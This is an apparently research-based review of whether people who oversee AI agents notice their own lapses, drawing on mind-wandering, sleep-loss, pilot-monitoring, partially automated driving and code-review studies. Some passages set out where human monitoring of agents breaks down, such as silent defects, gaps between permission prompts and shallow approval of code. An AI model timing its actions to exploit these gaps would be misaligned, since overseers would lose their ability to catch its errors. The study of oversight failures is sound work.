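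People's own reports matched the computer's guess 71% of the time when the feedback agreed with it, and 57% when the feedback contradicted it. False feedback was most persuasive when the brain signal had been weak and variable. It also reversed the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy:

| Feedback | Reports matching the computer's guess, low confidence | Reports matching the computer's guess, high confidence |
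|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the guess | 58% | 80% |
| Contradicted the guess | 66% | 46% |

The computer was wrong about 22% of the time during training, when the researchers told people which item to attend to. Some of the "false" feedback was therefore probably true, and a person who confidently agreed with it would have counted as confidently wrong. This could explain part of the reversal in confidence, but not the drop from 71% to 57%, because the computer made its guess before the feedback appeared and should have been wrong equally often in both cases.

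Polychroni and colleagues describe this kind of judgement as Bayesian inference, in which people weigh each piece of evidence by how reliable it seems. If the inner evidence and the outside sign are independent, an ideal reasoner would combine them like this:

odds of having wandered = odds from inner evidence × P(sign | wandering) / P(sign | attentive)

Suppose a person's inner evidence makes it equally likely that they wandered or paid attention, and a visible mistake follows 40% of lapses but only 10% of attentive periods. After a mistake, the odds of having wandered rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If no mistake appears, the odds are 60 to 90 and the probability falls to 40%, so the absence of a mistake is mild evidence of having paid attention. Every probe in Polychroni and colleagues' experiment included a circle, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a worrying red circle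 from that of a reassuring green one.

Inferring a lapse from a mistake is often sensible. Polychroni and colleagues stress that such inferences are not necessarily wrong and may help people return to the task when they don't notice the lapse directly.

### The cost of watching oneself

Overseers who get no outside signs of a lapse could watch their own minds more closely, but judging one's own performance may take resources away from the task. In four experiments, a total of 114 students briefly saw two patches of visual noise and decided which one contained a striped pattern. They usually also rated their confidence or bet points on the answer. The researchers measured perceptual sensitivity (d′) and metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the students' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

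If a single process produced both the decisions and the confidence, people who lost more perceptual sensitivity during a block of trials should also have lost more metacognitive sensitivity. The correlation between the two changes expected from simulations was about 0.41. The actual correlations in the four experiments ranged from −0.22 to 0.07, so people who lost more of one did not tend to lose more of the other.

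Two of the experiments required less self-judgement. When people had to rate or bet on every answer, their perceptual sensitivity fell by 0.20 from the first half of a block to the second, but it rose by 0.04 when they didn't have to do this in the first half. This suggests that making decisions and judging them draw on a shared, limited resource. Among 41 students who had brain scans, those with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex kept up their perceptual sensitivity better and began with better metacognitive sensitivity. The researchers think this area may supply part of the resource, but call their evidence suggestive.

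The blocks lasted four or five minutes, with breaks between them, so the experiments do not show how the effect would change over several hours of monitoring. People also judged their answers every few seconds, far more often than an overseer would need to. They were judging their decisions rather than checking whether their minds had wandered.

Monitoring one's own attention can improve performance. In *The Relationship between Self-Awareness of Attentional Status, Behavioral Performance*, people judged the orientation of a bar correctly 81.3% of the time when they monitored their attention, compared with 67.8% in another condition. They signalled when they thought their attention was at its peak, typically after two or three seconds. The benefit may have come from choosing a good moment to start. A reviewer of finished code can also wait for a good moment before opening the next file, but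 someone watching a live agent often can't choose when to pay attention.

### What if the mistake stays hidden?

These findings suggest that AI overseers will notice fewer of their lapses when the errors they miss have no immediate, visible consequence. People learn of their lapses partly from their mistakes, and an overseer who misses a silent defect sees no sign of a mistake.

A stronger version of this claim is that seeing no mistakes will falsely reassure overseers. In the example above, a person who saw no mistake was right to put the probability that their mind had wandered at 40% instead of 50%, because lapses in that task often led to visible mistakes. If an AI's errors stay hidden whether or not the overseer is paying attention, seeing no mistake is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 50%. An overseer who reasons as if mistakes would show will be too confident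 that they were paying attention. None of these experiments tested whether people adjust their reasoning when mistakes stop being visible.

Even the weaker version assumes that signs of a mistake help people notice lapses without being asked. Researchers in the experiments always asked about attention, so the results show that such signs influence people's answers, but not that they would interrupt a daydream, although an alarming error message probably would.

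The argument also assumes that nothing else replaces the missing sign. Readers catch themselves zoning out even though no error message alerts them, perhaps because they realise they cannot say what they have just read. A code reviewer who cannot explain what a function does has a similar clue, but one who checks the code shallowly lacks it because they feel they have understood the code.

*An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* notes that people can also judge the quality of their decisions without feedback, often remarkably well. In the study, patterns of brain activity that followed errors in a fast visual task could also predict people's accuracy and confidence in a later listening task. Because people can sometimes sense their own errors, an overseer who saw a problem but clicked "approve" out of habit could notice the mistake. This would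 probably help less if the overseer never took in the problem, because they would have nothing to compare their decision with.

There is also evidence that people can observe their own attention directly. The false signs in Polychroni and colleagues' experiments changed reports of mind wandering by only about five to nine percentage points, and people report more mind wandering even after errors they have not detected. Hidden mistakes should therefore make lapses harder to notice, but not impossible.

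A direct test would give two groups the same monitoring task and tell only one group about each miss. Both groups would press a key whenever they caught their minds wandering, while the researchers measured lapses in some other way. Feedback can also prevent lapses, as Mackworth found, so the researchers would have to compare the share of lapses that each group noticed rather than the number. If the two groups noticed the same share, the argument would fail.

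Conversely, a visible mistake can make overseers think they were inattentive when they weren't. If an AI error surfaces a week after a reviewer approved the work, the reviewer may sincerely conclude that they weren't paying attention, even if they read it closely but lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem. An employer who relies on such accounts after an incident could blame inattention when the reviewer needed training or better information.

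## Do tired people know how impaired they are?

Overseers who don't notice their own mistakes could still notice that they are tired. Someone who feels sleepy at three in the morning can ask to be relieved before missing anything. But this works only if people feel more tired as their attention gets worse, and sleep researchers disagree about whether they do.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one. People may know that they are tired, know how much worse they are performing, or know that they missed something at a particular moment. Evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

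### The Psychomotor Vigilance Task

Sleep researchers usually measure attention with the Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT), which typically lasts ten minutes. At unpredictable moments a millisecond counter starts running on a screen, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. Rested people took about 300 milliseconds on average in *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks* (Buckley, Helton and colleagues, 2016). By convention, any response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse.

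On the PVT, the stopped counter stays on the screen for a moment, so people can see how slow they were. Overseers get no such feedback, so good self-knowledge on the PVT might not fully carry over to their work.

### Two weeks of short nights

*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) provides the best-known evidence that tired people lack insight. The researchers randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and kept another 13 people awake for three nights. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that the people whose sleep was restricted took the PVT nine times a day. (Dinges also worked on the original experiment.) By the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day and the four-hour group 70. Their lapses kept rising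 at a nearly steady rate until the experiment ended, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable increase.

After two weeks, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had gone one night without sleep, and the four-hour group lapsed as often as people who had gone two nights without sleep. These comparisons come from Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's summary of the full paper.

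Sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed. They rose by about one point on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale in both the four-hour and six-hour sleep groups, compared with more than two points in the people who stayed awake for three days. Ratings didn't reliably differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups, although the four-hour group lapsed more. At the end of the two weeks, when performance was at its worst, both groups said they felt only slightly sleepy.

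The researchers described the shape of each trend with a curvature value, θ, which was close to 1 for lapses and 0.24 for the Stanford sleepiness ratings. If the change after d days is proportional to d^θ, lapses would have reached 7% of their eventual increase after one day and 50% after a week, while sleepiness would have reached 53% and 85%. Most of the increase in sleepiness therefore came early, and people felt only a little sleepier as their attention continued to get worse.

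Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that people were largely unaware of their growing deficits. The sleepiness ratings don't fully support this, because a person can feel only slightly sleepy and still know that they are responding slowly. Bower, though, reported in *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* that the short sleepers mentioned little difficulty thinking. People may also have got used to being tired and started rating it as normal. The groups were small, with 9 to 13 people each, but Banks and Dinges describe a similar mismatch in an experiment by Belenky and colleagues with 66 people.

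### Judging one's own performance

Other researchers have asked tired people how well they were doing. Baranski and colleagues (1994), in *On the ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, noted that nobody had yet tested whether sleep loss affects people's ability to judge their own performance. Results since then vary greatly by task, according to Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, a review of 28 studies. In Baranski's experiments, people were overconfident about their general knowledge and fairly accurate about how well they compared things they saw, and sleep loss did not change this until they had been awake for 54 hours. But sleep loss did make people more pessimistic about their logical reasoning and more overconfident about their vigilance, the ability an overseer most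 needs.

A later experiment found that tired people had better insight into their own vigilance. Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 adults awake and found that they judged their PVT speed accurately but thought their arithmetic was worse than it was, especially on hard problems. The PVT's visible counter may explain why they judged their speed more accurately. But after two nights of recovery sleep, they overestimated how much their PVT performance had improved, so an overseer returning from a weekend off may feel more recovered than they are.

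Drivers also seem to know that a sleepless night has impaired them. Lowrie and Brownlow (2020), in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, tested 30 young people in a simulator when they were rested, after 24 hours awake, and after enough wine to put them just over the Scottish drink-drive limit.

| Condition | Average braking reaction time | Self-rated ability to drive (out of 5) |
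|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.67 seconds | 4.7 |
| 24 hours awake | 2.13 seconds | 2.5 |
| Alcohol | 1.76 seconds | 2.8 |

Drivers who felt more impaired generally were more impaired. But as a group, they felt about equally affected by alcohol and lost sleep, even though lost sleep impaired their driving more. After a cup of coffee, the sleep-deprived drivers rated themselves fitter, up from 2.5 to 3.4, while their steering got slightly worse. The coffee test always came second, so fatigue from the longer session may explain the worse steering, but not why the drivers felt fitter.

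These drivers had two clues that an overseer may lack. They knew they had been up all night, and they could see the car drifting out of its lane.

### Can felt alertness predict performance?

A more demanding test is whether people's ratings rise and fall with their own performance. Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, studied 17 people who lived for about three weeks on "days" of almost 43 hours. Eight spent the equivalent of eight hours in bed per 24 hours, and nine spent 5.6. This schedule let the researchers separate the effects of time awake, accumulated sleep loss and the body clock. People rated their alertness from 0 to 100 close to each performance test.

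People's ratings of their own alertness were the best single predictor of performance on the PVT, on an addition test and on a test of matching symbols to digits. The ratings explained about 53% of the variation in PVT reaction times, after allowing for differences between people. But time awake, accumulated sleep loss and the body clock together explained 66%, and adding the ratings raised this to 73%.

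We can use the researchers' counts from 5,026 tests to check whether these ratings are good enough to decide when someone should stop work. The simple rule we test is to relieve anyone whose alertness rating is at or below a cutoff.

| Cutoff for relief | Tests with at least one lapse that the rule would prevent | Lapse-free tests that it would stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 | 9% | 2% |
| 68.5 | 40% | 22% |
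| 78.5 | 69% | 49% |

No cutoff on self-rated alertness predicts lapses well. Even when people rated their alertness above 83, 56% of their tests contained a lapse. A cutoff would work better for catching only severe impairment, because one slow response in ten minutes is a minor failure. In the group with little sleep, reaction times averaged about 2.6 seconds at the lowest alertness ratings and 0.45 seconds at the highest.

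Ratings were especially inaccurate in people with a sleep debt during the biological night, when the body clock promotes sleep. This was true even if they had woken only two to ten hours earlier. Bermudez and colleagues point out that night-shift workers are often in this position and may feel falsely reassured because they have recently slept.

A press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital describes a similar experiment in which people were worse at judging their own impairment. People on 20-hour "days" with 4.67 hours of sleep had five times as many lapses as a control group, but their self-rated alertness was unrelated to their vigilance. They were never awake for more than about 15 hours at a time, whereas Bermudez and colleagues kept people up for 28 hours or more. People may notice the effects of a very long day more easily than the effects of many short nights.

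### Self-judgement on five tests

The largest of these experiments found that people were poor judges of their own performance whether or not they had slept. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, randomly assigned 182 people to a night without sleep or a normal night at home. The next day, everyone took five short tests on a smartphone in the morning, at midday and in the afternoon. After each test, they rated their performance from 1 to 9.

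The researchers could not know what a person meant by a "7", so they used a crude measure of accuracy. They counted a rating as correct if it fell on the same side of the median as the person's actual score. Random guesses would be correct about half the time.

| Test | Median afternoon score, rested and sleepless | Ratings at or above the median, rested and sleepless | Estimated share of correct ratings, rested and sleepless |
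|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (press when a letter appears) | 491 and 536 ms | 69% and 54% | 44–55% and 41–52% |
| Mental addition | 10.1 and 8.3 correct a minute | 68% and 56% | 51–62% and 52–63% |
| Spatial working memory (recall the order of flashing squares) | 80% and 80% correct | 63% and 45% | 62–73% and 54–64% |
| Word memory | 93.8% and 91.7% correct | 76% and 50% | 63–73% and 57–67% |
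| Stroop (name a word's colour and ignore its meaning) | 1,060 and 1,112 ms | 65% and 50% | 46–57% and 45–56% |

The ranges in the last column are 90% credible intervals, meaning the true share has a 90% probability of lying within them. Across all five tests, people were right 59% of the time when rested and 55% when sleepless. The probability that sleep loss reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points was below 1%. Working memory showed the clearest sign of a reduction, with a 39% probability of a drop that large.

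Sleepless people rated their own performance lower on every test, and as a group they usually scored worse. But they could have lowered their ratings without observing their performance, just because they expected a sleepless night to hurt it. A person can't judge how badly they are affected from that general expectation alone.

The experiment does not establish that sleep loss leaves self-judgement intact. Rested people's judgements of their own performance were already close to guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further, as Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also required people to know how they compared with strangers. An overseer deciding whether to continue needs to compare their current performance with how they perform when rested, and no one took the next-day tests both rested and after sleep loss.

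### Noticing individual errors

The evidence that sleep loss impairs awareness of individual errors is more consistent, according to Boardman and colleagues' 2021 review. Much of it comes from brain signals that follow a wrong response. One, the error-related negativity, appears about 100 milliseconds after the mistake, whether or not the person notices it. Another, the error positivity, appears 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake and is larger when the person notices it.

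Few researchers have asked people about each response they give. Boardman and colleagues describe a study by Lust in which people who were short of sleep still recognised their correct responses but more often mistook errors for correct ones. Sundelin and colleagues cite another experiment in which three nights of restricted sleep made people less aware of their errors, while one night without sleep did not. This fits the earlier pattern, in which ordinary short nights may weaken self-knowledge more than a night without sleep.

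Nearly all the tasks in this research required people to hold back a response, as the SART does, so the typical error was pressing a key when they should not have. That resembles clicking "approve" out of habit. But someone who drifts off while watching a live agent does nothing, so they have no action to recognise as a mistake.

### Microsleeps

Buckley and colleagues define a microsleep as a period of 0.5 to 15 seconds when a person stops responding, with their eyes fully or partly closed and other signs of drowsiness. They cite studies in which 53% to 80% of people who were not sleep-deprived had microsleeps during monotonous tasks of up to an hour. Averages ranged from 29 to 79 an hour, and individual rates from none to 190.

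Their own experiment found far fewer microsleeps. In it, 23 rested people followed a moving disc with a joystick for half an hour after lunch and had about 50 microsleeps in total, or roughly four per person per hour. Two people accounted for 32 of them, and about half had none. Microsleeps became more frequent over the half-hour. When participants had to do the PVT at the same time, the total fell to five, but they had more slow responses than when they did the PVT alone (a median of 15 instead of 3). Giving an overseer more to do might therefore keep them awake but not attentive.

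PVT lapses and microsleeps may also affect different people. Innes, Poudel and Jones (2013) tested 16 people after a normal night and after four hours in bed, and Buckley and colleagues report that the number of PVT lapses did not reliably predict the number of microsleeps on a tracking task. Banks and Dinges, however, say that researchers generally assume PVT lapses in sleep-deprived people reflect microsleeps. Both could be right if rested people lapse mainly through inattention and very sleepy people mainly through falling asleep.

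Whether people notice their microsleeps is much less clear. Buckley and colleagues identified microsleeps from joystick movements and video of the face, so a camera might detect them without the person's help. These methods can count microsleeps but can't measure how many of them people notice. In one example, a participant's eyes began to close and the disc they controlled stopped moving. About four seconds later their eyes opened and went straight to the target, and half a second after that they were tracking it again. The participant clearly knew where to look, but may not have known they had been asleep.

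People can only work out afterwards that they had a microsleep, perhaps because their head jerked or something on the screen had moved. The participant's disc, for example, was visibly in the wrong place. An overseer, however, might open their eyes to scrolling text that looks much as it did before, even if an agent ran a command in the meantime.

### Requests for relief and end-of-shift reports

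To ask for relief, overseers must know that they are tired and judge that they are performing too poorly to continue. After a night without sleep, they would probably realise that something was wrong, although they might feel able to carry on after coffee. After two weeks of six-hour nights, they might not feel tired enough to ask. An employer who knows how long people have slept and been awake can tell when they are likely to be impaired without relying on how tired they feel, and could use this information to set shift limits.

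The abilities an overseer needs to write an accurate end-of-shift report depend on what the report claims. "I was struggling after 3 a.m." requires only that the overseer knew they were tired. It is useful even if they cannot say what they missed, because a colleague can recheck everything from 3 a.m. onwards. "I checked every action" requires them to know that they missed nothing at each moment, the ability that sleep loss most consistently impairs. An overseer who had slept for four seconds could sign that statement believing it was true, so colleagues would also have to recheck shifts that nobody reported as difficult.

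## Do pilots and drivers notice when they stop monitoring automation?

Well-rested people also stop watching machines that rarely need intervention. Airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars supervise such machines every day. This work is closer to AI oversight than a laboratory task such as pressing a key when a digit appears. Researchers have recorded what pilots and drivers missed and what they said about their attention, but have seldom asked whether they knew, at the time, that they had stopped monitoring.

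### Why reliable automation loses people's attention

People who supervise automation are out of the loop when they have lost track of what the system is doing, so they notice a failure late or not at all and struggle to take over. This can happen because of automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system too little, or because a display is confusing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France in which the pilots had set their descent in the wrong units and the display did not show the mistake.

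People who are out of the loop also become worse at anticipating hazards. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, put 48 drivers in a simulator with pedestrians and oncoming cars that might cross their path. Most drivers reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when they drove manually, but they more often reacted only afterwards when the car controlled its speed and steering.

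A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues, suggests why attention drifts away from automation. People with no pilot training did a simple flight simulation that included checking the engines for malfunctions. They caught over 70% when they checked the engines themselves. They caught far fewer when automation did the checking and they had to catch its failures while also steering and managing fuel. But their performance did not fall when watching the automation was their only job. They could evidently notice the failures, but had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it more.

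Experience encourages this choice. Suppose an automated system makes an error in one of every 1,000 periods, and its overseer stops monitoring in a fifth of all periods, chosen at random. In 5,000 periods the overseer lapses 1,000 times, and on average only one lapse coincides with an error. Because the other 999 do no harm, the overseer learns that lapses are safe and almost never has a reason to notice one.

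*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of drivers' brain responses, distinguishes two declines in attention. One begins soon after the automation takes over, because the task feels undemanding. The other comes from fatigue and builds up over a long drive, whether or not the car is automated.

### Pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that they were descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work so that one pilot flies while the other monitors and must call out when the plane nears or leaves an assigned altitude.

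Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how well pilots monitor a flight. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, each lasting about 16 minutes. Another airline pilot, working with the researchers, flew and volunteered no help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the monitoring pilot was thinking about the flight or about something else.

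The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made them all. They did no worse on later callouts than on earlier ones, perhaps because they seldom watched the instruments for long without a break. They were talking to someone or operating the aircraft's systems at 22% of the probes. But they made only 42% of the callouts that came due when they were busy with something else, compared with 82% of those that came due when they were only monitoring.

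When probed, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 36% of the time, and 43% of the time when they had no other task. Their minds wandered as much at the start of a flight segment as later. Casner and Schooler point out that experienced pilots already know how rarely they will need to act, whereas laboratory volunteers have to learn this while monitoring. If so, shorter shifts may help an experienced overseer less than a new one.

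Being assigned to monitor also seemed to matter in itself. When the plane was flying at its highest level of automation, both pilots had little to do except watch it, and they spent similar amounts of time on other tasks. But pilots were off task at 21% of the probes when they were responsible for flying, and at 41% when their job was to monitor. People who think of the agent as doing the work and themselves as only checking it might drift for the same reason.

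Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to other tasks, off-task thoughts or both. They found no such link for the other 12, although a pilot's mind could easily have wandered and returned between two probes.

### Did the pilots choose safe moments?

Mind wandering went with missed callouts during arrivals, but with successful ones during approaches. The researchers compared each callout with the pilot's answer to the next probe:

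| Phase of flight | Callouts made, pilot on task at the next probe | Callouts made, pilot off task at the next probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 91% (53 of 58) | 68% (15 of 22) |
| Approach | 70% (16 of 23) | 92% (12 of 13) |

During an arrival, the plane descends through a published series of altitudes, so as soon as the pilot calls out one, there is another to watch for. During an approach, air traffic controllers assign altitudes one at a time, and the crew often has to wait for the next instruction. Casner and Schooler conclude that pilots let their minds wander during these waits, when they had no callout to miss. Pilots' minds also wandered during arrivals, even though they had few such breaks.

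The paper's counts can show how well pilots confined their wandering to the breaks:

| Phase of flight | Off task during a break from callouts | Off task with a callout pending |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 47% (29 of 62 probes) | 33% (46 of 141) |
| Approach | 40% (32 of 81) | 21% (6 of 29) |

Pilots' minds wandered less when a callout was pending, but they still wandered at about three in ten of those probes overall. The timing is also less impressive than it first appears. On approaches, 84% of off-task thoughts fell within breaks, but so did 74% of all the probes, so wandering at random would have produced nearly the same result. (The paper gives the second figure as 84% too, but its counts, 81 of 110, come to 74%.)

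The timing of the probe might also explain the 92% success rate. The probe came after the callout, and a break often follows a successful callout during an approach. A pilot who concentrated until making the callout, then relaxed and let their mind wander, would count as off task. The figure is also imprecise because that group had only 13 callouts.

Pilots appear to have had some control over when their minds wandered. Casner and Schooler call the timing "at least circumstantial evidence" that pilots often knew their minds were wandering. But a pending altitude might hold a pilot's attention without the pilot thinking about where that attention is. The probes recorded only whether pilots' thoughts were on or off the flight, not whether pilots had been aware of drifting.

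The researchers did not measure whether pilots knew about their missed callouts either. A pilot might have realised ten seconds late that the plane had passed an altitude, or finished the flight believing they had made every callout. Asking each pilot afterwards how many they had missed would have given at least a rough answer.

Pilots showed no sign of timing their other tasks in the same way. They were busy at 19% of the moments when a callout was due, about as often as at any other time. They may have had no choice, since a pilot cannot easily ignore a controller's radio call, or they may have overestimated their ability to do two things at once.

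### What brings a pilot's mind back?

An earlier simulator experiment by the same researchers studied 18 pilots who were flying, rather than monitoring, an arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (for example, planning ahead), or something else.

| Situation | Task at hand | Flight more broadly | Something else |
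|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 26% | 53% | 21% |

More automation freed pilots to plan ahead, as its designers had hoped, and did not increase mind wandering. At both levels of automation, pilots' minds wandered when the flight was going well. Their minds also wandered more when they were not operating the controls (25%) than when they were (2%).

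These pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the less automated condition, so the comparison between the two levels is rough. The difference between success and failure is more useful for understanding oversight. Pilots who were about to miss a target could see the problem on their instruments and had to work to fix it, which may be why so few were thinking about something else. When an AI agent introduces a silent defect, its overseer sees no sign of a problem, just as on a flight that is going well.

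### Drivers who know they have stopped watching

Many cars now have Level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many drivers say they don't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's system, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's system were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

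Other drivers report a smaller change. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79% of questionnaire respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, and 62% said they did with the automation on. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described letting their minds wander, and even falling asleep, while using Autopilot.

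Some drivers also time their inattention, as the pilots may have done. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes drivers who used their phones or ate while satisfying the car's reminders to pay attention. But the pilots' breaks depended on when they would next have to act, while these drivers were working around reminders that are unrelated to when a hazard will appear.

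These reports show that people often know their own habits, but researchers need a separate measure of attention to learn whether drivers can tell how attentive they were on a particular drive.

### Comparing what drivers report with what they do

In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation supervised it for 15 minutes on a motorway. The car ahead then braked hard, and an alert prompted them to take over. Afterwards, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they had thought about things other than driving, compared with manual driving. The average was about 32. People whose trust in the automation had grown more during the session tended to report more mind wandering, but the correlation was weak (0.30).

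The researchers also tracked drivers' eyes for 24 seconds around when another car cut in. Drivers who reported more mind wandering tended to look back to the road less consistently after checking their mirrors (a correlation of −0.33) and to score lower on a broader measure of orderly scanning (−0.36). Their reports therefore contained some information about their attention, but explained only 11% to 13% of the variation in scanning. The comparison may understate what drivers knew, because they rated their mind wandering over the whole drive, while the eye tracking covered only those 24 seconds.

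Orderly scanning did not predict how quickly drivers took over. Most responded within about three seconds, though one took nearly 23. The researchers asked about mind wandering just after the emergency, so a driver who had reacted slowly might have inferred from this that they hadn't been paying attention. People in Polychroni and colleagues' experiments made the same inference after false signs that they had made a mistake.

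In *Bears in our midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) had a car with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back overtake each driver three times in an hour on a real motorway. Some drivers used Level 2 automation and others drove without it. After the drive, the researchers asked them what they remembered of the bear and how many times their minds had wandered. Drivers who remembered the bear better reported more lapses. They should have reported fewer if mind-wandering made drivers miss the bear and they counted their lapses accurately.

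Attentive drivers may also be better at noticing when their minds wander, and so report more lapses. Or drivers with attention to spare may have thought about other things and still seen the bear. Mueller and colleagues found that automation improved recall of the bear only among people already familiar with such systems, which is consistent with the second explanation. Either way, an employer who ranked overseers by how many lapses they reported could put some of the most attentive people at the bottom.

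Drivers seem better at recognising gradual changes in their behaviour. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars to 30 people who had never used such automation and recorded their driving for six to eight weeks. Over that time, drivers reported becoming more comfortable without monitoring the automation closely and doing more unrelated things while it was on. The recordings matched these reports for the group as a whole. The cars issued more warnings and drivers did more secondary tasks, although that second increase was not specific to automated driving. The warnings may have helped drivers notice the change in their behaviour.

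How drivers feel can change during a single drive without a matching change in their performance. In Schmidt, Kincses and colleagues' *Assessing Drivers' Vigilance State During Monotonous Driving* (2007), drivers on an ordinary motorway trip rated their own state as better towards the end, but neither their reaction times nor their brain activity had improved. Perhaps they felt better because they were nearly finished. If so, an overseer's confidence in the last half-hour of a shift may also be unreliable. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), giving drivers a second task also changed how hard they felt they were working, but had little effect on how they drove after taking over from the automation.

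### How far do these results apply to AI agents?

The pilots could time their mind wandering because they knew from the published altitudes what would next require their attention. Similarly, a person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can rely on a permission prompt to mark the end of a break. Someone watching a live agent has no such signal. The agent may read harmless files for ten minutes and then delete one, and an overseer whose attention drifts during the reading cannot know when it will end.

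The pilots' breaks were safe only in a narrow sense, because the experiment counted only missed altitude callouts. In 2013 an airliner crashed in San Francisco after its crew failed to notice that it had slowed to a dangerous speed during the approach, the phase that gives pilots the most time between callouts. Permission prompts create the same risk, because an overseer who concentrates at every prompt and relaxes in between could miss an error in a step that the designers thought too safe to need a prompt.

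Overseeing AI also differs from monitoring a plane or car. Gouraud and colleagues describe monitoring as scanning information and comparing it with references the operator has already learned. A pilot compares the altitude on the instrument with the assigned one, and a driver knows what a car drifting out of its lane looks like. An overseer deciding whether an agent's code does what a customer wanted may first have to work out what correct code would do. If they skip that step, they can look at the right lines at the right time without checking whether the code is correct.

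Research on pilots and drivers largely leaves out that kind of shallow checking. A missed callout is easy to identify because the pilot either spoke or didn't, but an overseer's click to approve an action looks the same whether it followed careful thought or was a reflex. The aviation and driving results are therefore a better guide to whether overseers notice that they have stopped paying attention than to whether they notice that they have checked superficially.

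AI overseers often have more time to react than a driver who must brake within three seconds, and judging open-ended work may hold their attention better than watching an altimeter. But they can still stop monitoring when they are busy with something else. When the pilots were occupied with other tasks, their minds wandered at only 10% of the probes, but they missed more than half of their callouts. An overseer who answers email while an agent runs may feel alert throughout, because they are paying attention to the email, and not notice that they have stopped monitoring the agent.

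## Do people checking the work of AI agents know when their checking has failed?

An approval alone doesn't show how carefully someone checked an AI agent's work, so *Looks Fine to Me* planted errors in an agent's code and recorded what people did to check it. It also asked them how well they thought they had checked.

### Poor checks that people remember

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight students and four professionals who regularly used generative AI. They asked the interviewees to recall times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully, and to say whether they had realised this at the time.

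Some had known at the time that they were checking less. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and another chose to think less about work that wasn't worth the effort. People said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right so far.

Others recognised the lapse only afterwards, if at all. One said that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another carried on until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

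According to the paper's abstract, people recognised their lapses only in retrospect. The interviews were more mixed, and the researchers warn against any simple claim about awareness. Interviews also cannot show how often lapses go unnoticed.

Several people also described staying busy without evaluating anything. They kept prompting the AI, approving its actions and telling it to fix things, but cared only whether the final result seemed to work.

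### Confident approval of faulty code

The researchers recruited people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python, and analysed data from 36 of them. Each person used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third.

The visible failures made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem, while the silent defects passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They moved on when the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

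After each task, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had usable results. People fixed the defect in 28 of these and handed in faulty code in 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

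| Round | Silent defects fixed | Average confidence when fixed | Average confidence when not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 36 (28%) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Second | 18 of 35 (51%) | 4.22 | 3.94 |

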